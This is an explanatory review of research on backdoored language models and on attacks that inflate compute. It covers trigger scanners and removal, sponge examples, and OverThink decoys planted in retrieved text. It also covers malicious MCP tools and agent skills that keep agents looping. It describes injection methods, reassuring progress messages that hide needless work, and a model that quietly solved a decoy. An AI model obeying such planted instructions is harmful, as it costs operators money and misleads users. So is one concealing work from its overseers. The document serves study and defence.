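In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) describe a Microsoft scanner that tries to recover the trigger from the model itself. They found that poisoned models often reproduce their poisoned training examples, so the scanner gives a model only the marker that opens a user's turn, samples 510 outputs in different ways and collects strings that recur. It then looks for strings that make the output more predictable, move it away from the model's usual reply and have little connection to the rest of the prompt in the model's internal calculations. Finally, it adds the ten best candidates to ordinary prompts and checks whether the model behaves differently.

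The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that an attacker had trained to repeat a fixed sentence, and five of six trained to write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but such a small sample is consistent with a false-alarm rate as high as 21%. The final check differed between the two behaviours, so a user still has to choose a check that would detect the misbehaviour. All the poisoned models learned their triggers in fine-tuning, so the results do not show whether a model would also reproduce 250 documents from a much larger pretraining set.

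The scanner assumes a fixed trigger that the model has memorised. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this assumption on a backdoor that responded to obsessive messages about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated outputs was related to the backdoor. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* instead tried to reconstruct triggers based on meaning from the model's internal activity. This worked for simple artificial backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

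A defender may not need the exact trigger to activate a backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that incomplete versions often worked, and in one small model a single token from the trigger set off the behaviour about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that entirely different words can also activate a backdoor. But an attacker can train the model to ignore inexact triggers. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data also made Pythia's German backdoor respond less often to similar phrases, while the real trigger still worked.

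Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looked for a backdoor's trigger phrase in a fine-tuned model's weights without running the model. On two small language models, the method identified part of the phrase in all 14 ordinary backdoors. When an attacker changed the training to hide the trigger's traces, the method failed on all 16 models. In eight of those models, the attacker had filled part of the network with random noise, and the trigger still worked every time.

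Other detectors monitor a model's internal activity while it runs. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), every method tested scored above 0.94 on a well-learned simple trigger, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Methods that use internal activity scored lower on a trigger that depended on context. Finding the internal signal may not be enough to stop the triggered behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) identified signals that distinguished fixed triggers from ordinary prompts almost perfectly, but some of these signals did not control the model's response.

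### Removing a backdoor

Ordinary safety training may leave a backdoor in place. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite 2024 work by Evan Hubinger and others in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove planted behaviours, and adversarial training made them harder to detect. Training on known failures can miss an unknown one, as in Go.

Developers can also intervene during training. In *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026), the defender poisons 1% of the training data to disrupt any backdoor an attacker has planted. This reduced attack success to near zero for all the trigger types tested, including one based on sentence structure. Poisoning less of the data did not reliably stop the stronger attacks. The method requires control of training, so it cannot help someone who downloads a finished model.

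For image classifiers, *IU* (2026) planted triggers too faint for people to see and then applied three common removal methods, including further training on clean images. Most attempts reduced the attack's success by less than 5%.

A defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues proposed in 2022 to average the classifier's outputs over several copies of an input, each with random noise added, so that a small secret change no longer controls the result. The defender must know roughly how large a change the attacker can make, and too much noise makes the classifier less accurate on ordinary inputs. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) proved that related methods, which use only the model's answers to chosen inputs, can weaken or remove some backdoors, even undetectable ones.

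## Inputs that make a single model run expensive

A resource attack can multiply the computing resources a system uses to produce an answer, even if the answer stays correct. In 2003 Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach described algorithmic complexity attacks, in which an attacker sends ordinary software the inputs that its algorithms handle most slowly. Many programs, for example, store data in a hash table, which uses a formula to assign each item to one of many slots. Storing 10,000 items takes roughly 10,000 steps if they spread out evenly. If an attacker picks items that all land in one slot, the program compares each new item with every earlier one, making 10,000 × 9,999 / 2, or about 50 million, comparisons. The attack exploits an algorithm that is fast on average but slow in the worst case, so it works even when the program has no bug in the usual sense.

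*Sponge Examples* (Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) found that two inputs of the same size can take a neural network very different amounts of time and energy to process, even though it applies the same weights to every input.

### Why some inputs cost more

The energy a network uses depends mainly on how many arithmetic operations the chip performs and how often it fetches numbers from memory. In the chip that Shumailov and colleagues simulated, one fetch from main memory used about as much energy as 527 multiplications.

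Chip designers save on both by exploiting zeros. Many networks pass each unit's result through a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero:

ReLU(v) = max(0, v)

Multiplying by zero adds nothing to the result, so some chips skip those operations. *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (Cinà, Demontis and colleagues, 2022) cites a finding that, on average, 44% of a network's operations involve a zero. An input that produces fewer zeros makes the chip perform more operations.

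Text is a larger source of variation. A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens from a fixed list of common words and fragments, and unusual text needs more tokens. In an example from Shumailov and colleagues, the 16-letter word "athazagoraphobia" becomes four tokens. A single typing error raises the count to seven, and a 16-character string of alternating letters and slashes becomes 16 tokens.

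The length of the output matters even more than the length of the input. A language model runs once for each token it writes, adds that token to the text so far, and runs again until it produces a stop token. Shumailov and colleagues give a simplified formula for a translation model in which the amount of computation grows with the number of input tokens times the number of output tokens. If unusual spelling produces four times as many input tokens and makes the translation ten times as long, that product grows 40-fold, even though the attacker sends no more characters.

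### Sponge examples

Shumailov and colleagues named their inputs sponge examples because they soak up energy. They searched for these inputs in two ways. One is a genetic search, which needs only a measurement of the energy or time each input takes. An attacker with the model's weights can estimate the energy by counting operations, and one without them can time the replies. In each round, the search keeps the top tenth of inputs by this measure as parents. For text, it joins the left part of one parent to the right part of another and changes some words at random. For images, it takes each pixel from one parent or the other.

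The gradient search requires the weights and looks for an image x that makes the network's internal signals as large as possible:

maximise over x: ‖a₁‖ + ‖a₂‖ + … + ‖a_K‖

Here a_k is the list of activations in layer k, and ‖a_k‖ is the square root of the sum of their squares. When activations are larger, fewer of them tend to be zero. The researchers used this search only on images, because it follows the slope by changing the input in tiny steps, and words can't be changed that way.

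The first version of the paper, from June 2020, reported that these attacks raised energy use by a factor of 10 to 200, a range that applies to language tasks. Shumailov and colleagues gave a best case of 197 times the energy and 70 times the time, although the largest energy factor in their main table of results is 157. The revised version of 2021 put the typical large increase at about 30 times. Much of the difference comes from the energy given for normal inputs, which is the baseline for each factor. For one grammar test, the first version put the simulated energy of an ordinary 15-character input at 4.3 millijoules and that of the best sponge examples at 87 millijoules, a factor of 20. The revised version put them at 505 and 584 millijoules, a factor of 1.2.

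The revised version also measured energy on a real graphics processor, relative to ordinary text of the same length:

| Task | Characters | Random strings | Sponge examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging grammar | 50 | 1.9× | 2.1× |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | 50 | 13.5× | 26.6× |
| Translating English to French | 15 | 2.7× | 4.3× |
| Translating English to German | 15 | 1.6× | 27.8× |
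| Translating English to Russian | 15 | 2.8× | 26.4× |

On the pronoun task, an attacker could get half the effect of the search by entering nonsense text. The search made the most difference in translation to German and Russian, where it could find inputs that made the model keep generating output.

The team then attacked Microsoft's Azure translation service, knowing nothing about its design. Each of four searches kept a pool of 500 inputs, all 50 characters long, and ran for 50 rounds, guided only by response time. Ordinary text took about one millisecond. All four searches found much slower inputs, and the slowest took about six seconds, or 6,000 times as long. Some translations ran to thousands of characters, and the service gave its output confidence scores above 0.9.

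The factor of 6,000 describes the slowest input found, and it is large partly because the normal response time was only about one millisecond. If the normal time had been ten milliseconds, the same six-second delay would give a factor of 600. The researchers could not measure Azure's energy use, and on their own equipment two similar servers sometimes differed tenfold. The delay is still hard to dismiss, since it occurred on a paid public service. Limiting the number of requests would not prevent it, because the attacker makes each request take longer instead of sending more. The team warned Microsoft and shared a draft of the paper.

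Sponge examples worked less well on models that the attacker could not query. Text evolved against one English–German translator took that translator 26 to 43 times the normal time or energy to process, depending on the hardware and the measure. Such text took three other translators only about 1.6 to 3.3 times the normal amount.

### Why image classifiers suffered less

Software usually crops or scales every picture to a fixed size before a classifier receives it, and the classifier then runs once. An attacker can therefore raise the energy use only by reducing the number of zeros the chip can skip. For ResNet-50, a common classifier, an ordinary photograph used 84.2% of the energy that the simulated chip would have needed if it skipped nothing, so no image could raise the energy use by more than 19%. The image found by the gradient search used 86.3%, an increase of less than 3%.

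Across seven classifiers, Shumailov and colleagues found that energy use rose by about 1–3%, too little to measure reliably on a graphics processor. The paper's first version gave a figure of up to 8%, which fits a comparison with random noise rather than with photographs. When a chip saves more energy by skipping calculations, an attack can remove more of that saving. On Light Blue Touchpaper, a blog by Cambridge security researchers, the team advised engineers to pay particular attention to the worst case when a chip's optimisations widen the gap between the worst case and the average.

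### Raising the cost of every input

An attacker who needs a new sponge example for each request has to keep searching and keep sending. Sponge poisoning avoids this by changing the model during training, so that ordinary inputs become expensive. Cinà and colleagues assume that the victim pays an outside company to train a classifier, or trains it jointly with other parties, and that the attacker controls some of the updates to the weights. The attacker's training goal is

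minimise over θ: sum of L(x, y, θ) over all examples − μ × sum of E(x, θ) over the attacker's examples

L is the usual loss, E measures energy use, and μ sets the strength of the attack. The intended value, V − λR, includes a penalty for resource use. The attacker reverses the sign of that penalty, so training rewards the network for using energy.

To measure energy, Cinà and colleagues needed to count activations that are not zero. A plain count jumps from 0 to 1, which gives a gradient nothing to follow, so they replaced it with a smooth version:

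E = sum over all activations φ of φ² / (φ² + σ)

With σ at 0.0001, an activation of 0.1 counts as 0.99 and an activation of 0 counts as 0. Raising the activation from 0.1 to 10 adds only 0.01, so training spreads small signals through the whole network. Rewarding large activations instead, as the gradient search for sponge examples does, strengthened the units that were already active but activated hardly any others.

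In tests of two networks on three sets of images, sponge poisoning raised simulated energy use by 12–57%. Accuracy never fell by more than 2.4 percentage points, and on one set of images it rose. For the larger network trained on photographs of faces, skipping zeros saved 37% of the energy before the attack and less than 2% after it. The attack worked about as well when the attacker controlled 5% of the training updates as when they controlled 15%.

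A victim who checks only accuracy would accept such a model. A limit on energy use may not help much, because the attacker can lower μ until the model just meets the limit, and the victim doesn't know how much energy an honestly trained model would use. Changing the sign back and training further repairs the model, but the victim may have hired the attacker because they couldn't afford to train the model themselves.

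A 57% increase is small compared with the increases for language models, but it applies to every input, which matters on a battery-powered phone. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Energy-Latency Attacks to On-Device Neural Networks via Sponge Poisoning*, tested small networks on phones and concluded that newer processors with built-in accelerators may be more vulnerable than older ones without them. They cite a Samsung chip that performs 3.6 trillion operations per joule on a network with no zero weights and 11.5 trillion when three quarters of the weights are zero. These figures show how much a chip's efficiency can depend on zeros, but they don't measure the attack's effect, because sponge poisoning removes zeros from activations rather than weights.

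Later attacks need less access to training. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) cites SkipSponge, which directly alters the weights of a trained model. The paper itself extends sponge examples to spiking neural networks, whose units communicate in brief pulses, and includes both a universal attack and attacks on individual inputs.

### Output that does not end

An attacker can raise the cost of running a language model more directly by keeping it from ending its reply. As a rough approximation, suppose the model has the same probability q of producing the stop token at every step. The average reply then has 1/q tokens, or 200 if q is 0.005. An input that cuts q to 0.00005 raises the average to 20,000, unless the developer has set a lower limit. Gao and colleagues planted this behaviour through fine-tuning. An attacker can also look for prompts or images that produce it in an unmodified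 model.

A model that describes an image runs once per word, unlike an image classifier, which runs only once, so an attacker can use the picture to lengthen the description and increase the computation. *OVERTHINK* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) cites several attacks of this kind on image captioning and on larger models that combine vision and language. It also points out that these attacks have a weakness because the user sees the output. Someone who asks for a caption and gets several pages of text will know something has gone wrong.

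### OverThink

An attacker can make a reasoning model generate extra tokens in the working it writes out before answering. Providers bill for these reasoning tokens, but companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not show them to users. Two identical answers can therefore differ greatly in cost without the user noticing.

In the OverThink attack, which Kumar and colleagues first described in 2025 and extended in 2026, the attacker plants a decoy problem in a web page, document or code repository that an application will retrieve. This is an indirect prompt injection, but its aim is to leave the answer alone. Let q be the user's question, z the retrieved text and R(q, z) the number of reasoning tokens. The attacker wants to

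choose z to maximise E[R(q, z)], while keeping the answer close to the one the model would have given

The expectation averages over repeated runs. The attack has four stages:

1. Choose a type of problem that leads to long reasoning.
2. Search for versions of it that take even longer.
3. Write instructions that make the model solve the problem but keep the solution out of its answer.
4. Insert the result into text that the application will retrieve.

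For the first stage, Kumar and colleagues compared six types of problem on OpenAI's o1 and o1-mini and on DeepSeek-R1:

| Decoy | Average reasoning tokens |
|---|---|
| Sudoku | 21,080 |
| Markov decision process | 14,932 |
| ARC visual puzzles | 11,200 |
| 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad | 8,923 |
| SimpleBench questions | 2,030 |
| Quantum problems | 1,464 |

A problem's difficulty for people poorly predicts how many tokens a model will use on it. A simple Sudoku took more than twice as many tokens as an olympiad problem. Kumar and colleagues suggest that models reason longest when a task has many small steps they can check, because each failed check sends them back to try again. On problems they cannot check, they have less to guide them and stop sooner. This hypothesis fits the six averages, but the experiment did not test it. For most of the attacks, the researchers used a Markov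 decision process, here a calculation of the long-run reward from each state of a small imaginary system.

Gradients help little in the second stage because the attacker has no particular output to aim for. The attacker instead uses a search like the genetic one for sponge examples, but has a language model write the new versions. The attacker gives this model some of the best decoys so far, asks it for unusual variations, and measures how much reasoning each one causes. The score is the average logarithm of the token count over several runs, which keeps one unusually long run from deciding the result.

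The third stage can fail if the model flags the unrelated decoy problem as suspicious or reports its solution to the user. Kumar and colleagues gave the model a plausible reason to solve the decoy and let the result change only a small detail of the answer. In one of the three attempts they describe, the model's reasoning identified the request as odd and set the decoy aside. In another, the decoy was so long that the model skipped the calculations and assumed a result. In the third, the model did the full calculation and did not mention it in the answer.

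In the last stage, the attacker can either insert a general template into any document or write the decoy into one particular document, so that the facts a reader needs appear to depend on the decoy.

### How much the reasoning grew

Kumar and colleagues tested the general template on nine models. FreshQA asks factual questions alongside long Wikipedia articles, SQuAD uses short Wikipedia passages, and MuSR consists of stories that need several steps of reasoning. The results for o1 were:

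| Questions | Reasoning tokens, normal | Under attack | Factor | Accuracy, normal | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQA | 570 | 7,150 | 13× | 91% | 95% |
| SQuAD | 160 | 7,440 | 46× | 100% | 100% |
| MuSR, murder mysteries | 1,300 | 7,710 | 6× | 74% | 72% |
| MuSR, finding objects | 720 | 7,320 | 10× | 34% | 30% |
| MuSR, assigning people to tasks | 1,180 | 7,540 | 6× | 56% | 64% |

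The highest factor on MuSR was 12, for o4-mini on finding objects. The attack added about 7,000 tokens both where the factor was 46 and where it was 13. The factor of 46 is so much higher because SQuAD questions are easy enough that o1 normally spends only 160 tokens on them. The number of added tokens is therefore more useful than the factor for estimating a bill.

Accuracy rose in some tests and fell in others. Claude 3.7's accuracy on the murder mysteries fell from 80% to 66%, a drop of seven questions out of 50. Decoys woven into the document had a stronger effect, raising GPT-5's reasoning on FreshQA from about 560 tokens to 15,500, a factor of 27.7. But they were harder to hide, and GPT-5's score for keeping to the user's question fell from 100% to 90%.

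The attacker does not need to query the target model. Text optimised on o1 increased DeepSeek-R1's reasoning 12-fold, slightly more than text optimised on DeepSeek-R1 itself. Newer models were not more resistant. o3-mini and GPT-5 both used about 560 tokens on a FreshQA question without an attack, but under attack o3-mini used 2,180 and GPT-5 used 3,610. Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, used about 3,900 tokens under attack, more than twice as many as Claude 3.7.

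When a model spends thousands of tokens on a puzzle that changes one word of its answer, it may be ignoring the computation it uses, as the agents that kept querying a useless search tool seemed to do. Or it may wrongly judge that the puzzle matters, based on the planted text. OverThink's experiments do not separate the two explanations. In either case, these attacks differ from sponge examples for image classifiers, which increase the computation used by a fixed procedure, whereas a reasoning model's training has shaped how long it works on a problem.

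### Coding agents and who pays

The paper's abstract gives an increase of up to 17 times for coding agents, with no setting specified. The largest increase in the detailed results, which the conclusion also gives, is 12.7 times, from 722 reasoning tokens to 9,175. It occurred when OpenCode, an open-source agent, ran the model Kimi K2.6 with a decoy in a skill file, which tells an agent how to do a certain type of task. The same kind of attack increased reasoning 4.3 times in OpenAI's Codex and 2.8 times in Anthropic's Claude Code. All the programs the agents wrote still passed their tests.

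For Claude Code, the reasoning count understates the cost. Its other output grew from about 2,500 tokens to 10,500, partly because agents wrote extra programs to solve the decoy. (Agents can also run up costs through repeated tool calls, the subject of the next section.)

A person with a flat subscription or a free account pays nothing extra for the hidden reasoning. The company behind the application pays for it, either in fees to the model's provider or in its own computing costs. A developer who is billed by the token pays for it directly. At $10 per million tokens, the price that Kumar and colleagues give for GPT-5, the extra 3,000 or so tokens on a FreshQA question cost three cents, or $30,000 for a million questions. Subscribers still wait longer for replies, and they may get an incomplete answer or none if the model reaches its output limit while reasoning.

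### Filtering and paraphrasing

Three commercial or open-source detectors of malicious prompts flagged none of the attacks. A decoy contains no forbidden content, only a mathematics problem. Kumar and colleagues then tried two defences that change the retrieved text before the reasoning model receives it. In filtering, GPT-4o keeps only what is relevant to the user's question. In paraphrasing, a model rewrites the text. On MuSR they found:

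| Defence | Decoy | Reasoning tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No attack | 540 | 60% |
| None | General template | 3,710 | 100% |
| Filtering | General template | 3,030 | 0% |
| Filtering | Woven into document | 450 | 30% |
| Paraphrasing | General template | 250 | 50% |
| Paraphrasing | Woven into document | 820 | 40% |

Against the general template, filtering left most of the extra reasoning in place, and the model answered every question wrongly. Filtering did remove the woven decoys, but accuracy dropped to 30% (the paper's text gives 40%), presumably because the filter removed facts along with the decoy. Paraphrasing brought reasoning below the normal level in one case and to 1.5 times that level in the other, a better result than the paper suggests when it describes the defences as largely ineffective.

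The accuracy figures are weak evidence, since it is hard to believe that an attack raised accuracy from 60% to 100%. The paper also does not show how filtering or paraphrasing affects clean documents, so these defences may reduce accuracy even when nobody is attacking. Kumar and colleagues suggest using only the user's question to decide how much reasoning to allow, because the attacker doesn't control the question. Choosing a lower effort setting was not enough, as the attack still raised reasoning from 350 tokens to 4,940 at o1's lowest setting.

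### Contradictions instead of decoys

An OverThink decoy is a separate task, so a detector that looks for out-of-place problems could find it. *CODE* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) lengthens reasoning without a decoy. The attack targets retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a database for documents relevant to a question and adds them to the model's prompt. The attacker plants a document that contradicts itself. For example, it states that exactly two of three claims are true but supplies evidence for only one. Each part looks plausible, and the model keeps trying to reconcile them.

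One language-model agent designs a contradiction, another writes it into a passage close enough to the question for the search to retrieve, and a third varies the style to lengthen the reasoning further. The contradiction accounts for most of the increase. With one planted document per question, reasoning became 5.3 to 24.7 times as long across five commercial models and two sets of 200 questions. Qwen-Plus had the largest increase, from about 2,250 tokens to 55,700. On the same questions, GPT-5.1's reasoning grew from 447 tokens to 3,376.

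Each of these factors is the average under attack divided by the normal average. Zhang and colleagues also computed a factor for each question and averaged those, which gave averages of 12.7 to 43.5. The second method gives easy questions more influence. If two questions normally take 100 and 1,000 tokens and both take 2,000 under attack, the first method gives a factor of 3.6 and the second gives 11.

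Accuracy rose for every model on both sets of questions. DeepSeek-R1, for instance, went from 50% to 75% on one of them. The likely reason is that the attacker builds each document around the reference figure and includes it as one of the three conflicting claims, so the model receives the right number along with two wrong ones. This design makes the attack hard to notice, but it requires the attacker to know the answer to each question and prepare a document for it. The search retrieved the planted document every time, which might not happen if the attacker had less control over the wording. OverThink's general template needs neither the answers nor a separate document for each question, so it suits an attacker who wants to affect many unknown questions.

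Zhang and colleagues tested three instructions to reason briefly and a filter that scores how trustworthy each document is. The best defence for each model cut the factor from 24.7 to 2.9 for Qwen-Plus and from 7.6 to 2.1 for GPT-5.1, but none brought it back to one. For DeepSeek-R1, the lowest factor was 5.3. Filtering is difficult here because honest sources also disagree, and a model that did not reason about disagreements would be less useful.

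Other attacks on reasoning length require more access or are easier to detect. Kumar and colleagues describe one that makes a model produce up to nine times as many reasoning steps by adding a string of text to the prompt, but the attacker needs the model's weights. Others require many queries to the target model, which a provider might notice, or distort the question so badly that a simple check would catch the attack.

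For a robot, delay may matter more than the cost of running the model. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) placed text in scenes that robots view through vision-language models. The text reliably slowed the robots only when it made the situation appear to need careful reasoning, and combinations of several such elements worked much better than single sentences. The attack again uses a genetic search, which it speeds up by checking the first 32 tokens of each reply. Certain words there indicate that the reply will be long, so the attacker can discard most candidates without waiting for the model to finish.

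## Agents led into long and costly chains of tool calls

OverThink's decoy lengthens a single reply, so the model's limit on reply length also limits how much text the attack can add. An agent calls its model many times during a task, and each call usually processes the results of all the earlier ones. An attacker who controls one tool can therefore increase the computation in two ways, by making the agent take more steps and by making each step add more text for later calls to process.

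### How the cost of a task grows

A language model keeps no memory between calls, so later calls must process the history again: the starting instructions, the user's task, and every tool call and result so far. Let B be the number of tokens in the starting context and d the number that each turn adds. The first call reads B tokens, the second reads B + d, the third reads B + 2d, and so on. Over n turns the agent reads

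total input = nB + dn(n − 1)/2

If the context starts at B = 4,000 tokens and grows by d = 2,000 tokens per turn, the model processes 4,000 + 6,000 = 10,000 tokens over two turns. Over twenty turns, it processes 80,000 + 380,000 = 460,000 tokens, which is 46 times as many for ten times as many turns.

A cap on each call does little to limit this growth. The twentieth call reads 42,000 tokens, so a cap of 50,000 per call would never take effect, even though the whole task reads more than nine times that amount. Output adds up in the same way. If each reply is capped at 16,384 tokens, six replies can total 98,304.

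Text that arrives early uses more tokens than text that arrives late, because each later call processes it again. In a 20-turn task, the model processes a 2,000-token result from the first turn 19 times, for a total of 38,000 tokens, but processes a result from the nineteenth turn only once. A single oversized result can therefore greatly increase token use. In one test in *Bounded Autonomy*, Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) padded one tool result per task with up to 512 kilobytes of repetitive text, and an undefended agent's average use rose from 179,400 to 912,800 tokens.

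With caching, the provider stores its work on text it has already processed and charges less when the next call begins with the same text. Of the 460,000 tokens in the 20-turn example, only 42,000 are new. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the full price, the 20 turns cost as much as 83,800 full-price tokens and the two turns as much as 6,400, so the 20 turns cost 13 times as much as the two turns instead of 46 times. Rereading costs less with caching, but its cost still grows with the square of the number of turns. The discount disappears if the agent waits so long between calls that the provider deletes the stored work.

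In *Persistent Billable State*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) derived the same formula and measured how much rereading costs in practice. They ran agents on tasks with two providers, keeping all old tool results in some runs and dropping or summarising them in others. Keeping all the results cost 21–36% more on average, after allowing for cached input. The number of turns an attack could sustain made a larger difference. When a malicious tool sent Llama-3.3-70B large results from the start, every run ended within two turns. A version of the attack that started with small results and enlarged them later made the agent read about 17 times as much, relative to its first call.

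### A tool that withholds its answer

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, built an attack that makes an agent call a tool repeatedly. The attacker controls a tool server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. The attacker edits only text that the agent reads, such as the tool's input descriptions and progress messages, and leaves the user's request, the model and the tool's final result unchanged. When the agent calls the tool, the server reports that the job is unfinished and requests another call containing long filler text. It rejects incomplete filler and returns the ordinary result only after a set number of steps.

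The attacker's goal is a constrained maximisation:

choose θ to maximise E[C(τ)], subject to P(success) ≥ p_min

Here θ is the server's text, τ is the resulting sequence of calls and replies, C(τ) is the number of tokens the model outputs over the whole task, and p_min is the lowest success rate the attacker will accept. The attacker increases R in V − λR and tries to keep V unchanged.

Zhou and colleagues improved the server's text with a tree search that, like KataGo's, balances promising options against rarely tried ones. Each branch is one small edit. The search first rewards edits that keep the agent taking orderly steps, and it rewards longer output only once an edit does that.

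They tested six models on two benchmarks, with 261 questions from ToolBench and 203 from BFCL. The ToolBench results were:

| Model | Output tokens, normal | Under attack | Factor | Task success, normal | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 260 | 81,830 | 315× | 98.1% | 96.2% |
| Qwen-3-32B | 638 | 65,273 | 102× | 94.6% | 80.5% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 634 | 63,694 | 100× | 95.0% | 83.1% |
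| Mistral Large | 127 | 61,354 | 483× | 90.8% | 81.2% |
| Llama-DeepSeek-70B | 197 | 65,546 | 333× | 86.6% | 78.9% |
| Seed-32B | 1,298 | 85,037 | 65.5× | 90.4% | 84.3% |

The factor ranged from 65.5 to 658 across both benchmarks. It was highest for Mistral Large on BFCL, where average output rose from 87 tokens to 57,255. Average output under attack was between 57,000 and 91,000 tokens in all 12 tests, so, as with OverThink, most of the variation in the factor comes from the length of the normal answers.

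Llama-3.3-70B's task success fell from 98.1% to 96.2%, the smallest drop of the 12. On BFCL, Llama-DeepSeek-70B fell from 95.4% to 76.3%, which users might well notice. The figures measured under attack may understate task success, because they count only runs that both solved the task and produced the long chain of calls.

Much of the extra output came from the staged procedure rather than the search. A handwritten version of the procedure made Llama-3.3-70B write 71,032 tokens on ToolBench. The search helped more with Qwen-3-32B, raising its output from 37,425 tokens to 65,273 and the share of successful attacks from 51.3% to 80.5%.

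The attack also affected other users of the same machines. A server must hold its work on each unfinished conversation in memory. Peak use of that memory rose from less than 1% in most normal runs to 35–74% under attack, and harmless jobs running alongside slowed by about half on average. Measured energy use for Llama-3.3-70B on ToolBench rose from 5.63 watt-hours to 3,159. Zhou and colleagues also asked models to monitor their own behaviour and had two safety models judge the full record of each run. These monitors flagged fewer than 3% of the attacks, which, like OverThink's decoys, contain nothing forbidden.

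All of this took place in a simulator. The tools returned fixed placeholder results, and every task needed only one tool.

### The same method in a working assistant

Dong and Lu (2026), in *Clawdrain*, tried a similar attack on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. Users extend OpenClaw with add-ons called skills, which contain written instructions and sometimes programs. The malicious skill presents its needless steps as a check that the data provider requires, then returns the correct data. The researchers ran it in a complete OpenClaw installation on their own paid accounts with three commercial models. They tested three settings, of which the heaviest demanded 40 times as much filler per step as the lightest and at least five steps instead of two. The median results were:

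| Model | Input tokens, normal | Light attack | Medium attack | Heavy attack | Cost, normal | Cost, heavy attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13,337 | 57,363 | 91,556 | 218,697 | $0.019 | $0.286 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 54,011 | 149,523 | 147,991 | 154,844 | $0.008 | $0.023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60,593 | 256,792 | 229,354 | 310,394 (failed) | $0.187 | $1.011 |

These totals cover all the model calls in a task. They rose by a factor of between 2.74 (DeepSeek under the medium attack) and 16.40 (Gemini under the heavy attack).

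DeepSeek used about the same number of tokens at all three settings because it soon wrote a script that could produce thousands of predictable filler characters from one short command. Gemini wrote some of the filler directly before switching to a script, and its output never exceeded 1,273 tokens. Even with scripts, the models still had to take the extra steps and reread the growing history at each one. Dong and Lu also tried a version in which one required value changed at every step, so that agents could not submit old filler again. This version used more input than the original at the heaviest setting, but DeepSeek read the new value each time and updated its script.

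Claude spent more of its effort on trial and error. Under the heavy attack, its history outgrew the context window, the most text the model can process at once, so OpenClaw had to condense the history. Claude then failed to return the expected result. This failed run cost about five times as much as a normal request, the most of any entry in the table. (Its token count is partly an estimate, the size of the full context window plus the tokens used afterwards.) *Persistent Billable State* reports a similar pattern in an earlier version of the Clawdrain study, where attacks generally used six to seven times the normal number of tokens and a costly failure used about nine times. A study that counted only attacks with a correct final answer would omit such runs, even though the victim pays for them and gets nothing.

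The dollar figures are upper limits because Dong and Lu priced all input at the full rate, although 91–95% of it came from the cache under the heavy attack. If cached tokens cost a tenth as much, the cost of Claude's input would rise 3.1-fold instead of 5.1-fold. The cost of Gemini's input would still rise about 16-fold, because about nine tenths of it was cached with or without the attack.

What a user sees depends on the interface. A chat window may show every tool call along with the filler. A terminal that summarises the agent's work may show only short progress messages, and the malicious skill includes instructions to make these reassuring. A scheduled task may show nothing while it runs, though the calls still appear in logs and usage records. In one successful run, Gemini made nine extra model calls and took 56 seconds longer than normal. A person waiting for a simple answer might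 notice that delay, but Dong and Lu did not test this.

### Why the two results are so far apart

The factor of 658 in the simulator and the factor of 16 in OpenClaw can't be compared directly to judge which system is safer, because the two studies measured different tokens and started from very different baselines. Zhou and colleagues counted output tokens, while Dong and Lu's headline figure is for input tokens. A normal answer in the simulator took between 87 and 1,298 output tokens, whereas a normal OpenClaw request took between 13,337 and 60,593 input tokens, because OpenClaw sends its own instructions, workspace files and the text of every enabled skill with each call. Adding 60,000 tokens would multiply a baseline of 87 by about 691 but only about double a baseline of 60,593.

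Comparing only output tokens removes one of these differences. Under Clawdrain, output rose by a factor of 2.1 to 15.6 and never exceeded 5,333 tokens, less than a tenth of the smallest total in the simulator. Scripts explain part of that gap, since the simulated agents had to write the filler themselves. But the two studies also used different models and demanded different amounts of filler, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from moving the attack to a real deployment. Finding out would require running the same models, tasks and malicious tool in both settings.

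*Persistent Billable State* reports a factor of 14,293, far larger than either study's, but uses yet another baseline. It divides the input of a whole session by the input of its first call, which began with a request of only two to ten tokens. Even a session with no attacker scores well above one by this measure, and the 20-turn example at the start of this section would score 115. The most expensive attack session in the study cost $3.40, compared with $0.025 for the most expensive harmless one. These amounts are small, so an attacker would need many tasks, or a popular tool, to run up a large bill.

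### Waiting for a job that never finishes

A tool can keep an agent busy without giving it false information. In *OverServe* (Yu, Mamo and colleagues, 2026), the attacker is a customer of a software company that charges a flat subscription for its agent. The customer adds a tool that truthfully reports whether a background process, such as a staff directory update, has finished. The customer then gives the agent an ordinary task and also asks it to confirm that the process is complete. If new updates keep arriving, the process never finishes, and the agent may keep checking at the company's expense long after it has done the task.

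Yu and colleagues separated the causes in a test of Qwen3.8-27B with a limit of 40 model turns. With the original request, the agent made four tool calls and ignored the added tool. When it had to confirm a process that was already complete, it made five calls. When updates kept arriving, it made 40 calls and reached the limit. When the updates stopped after the tenth, it made 37 calls and stopped normally.

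On tasks from ten benchmarks, the largest increase was 93.88-fold, when Claude Sonnet 5 went from 29 requests to about 2,700. All the attacked runs passed the tasks' original checks. The same model's increases were often smaller, averaging about fourfold on five benchmarks of business tasks, compared with 19-fold for Qwen. Yu and colleagues selected the tasks and simulated the endless updates. Many runs ended only at a limit the researchers had set, so a higher limit might have produced larger increases.

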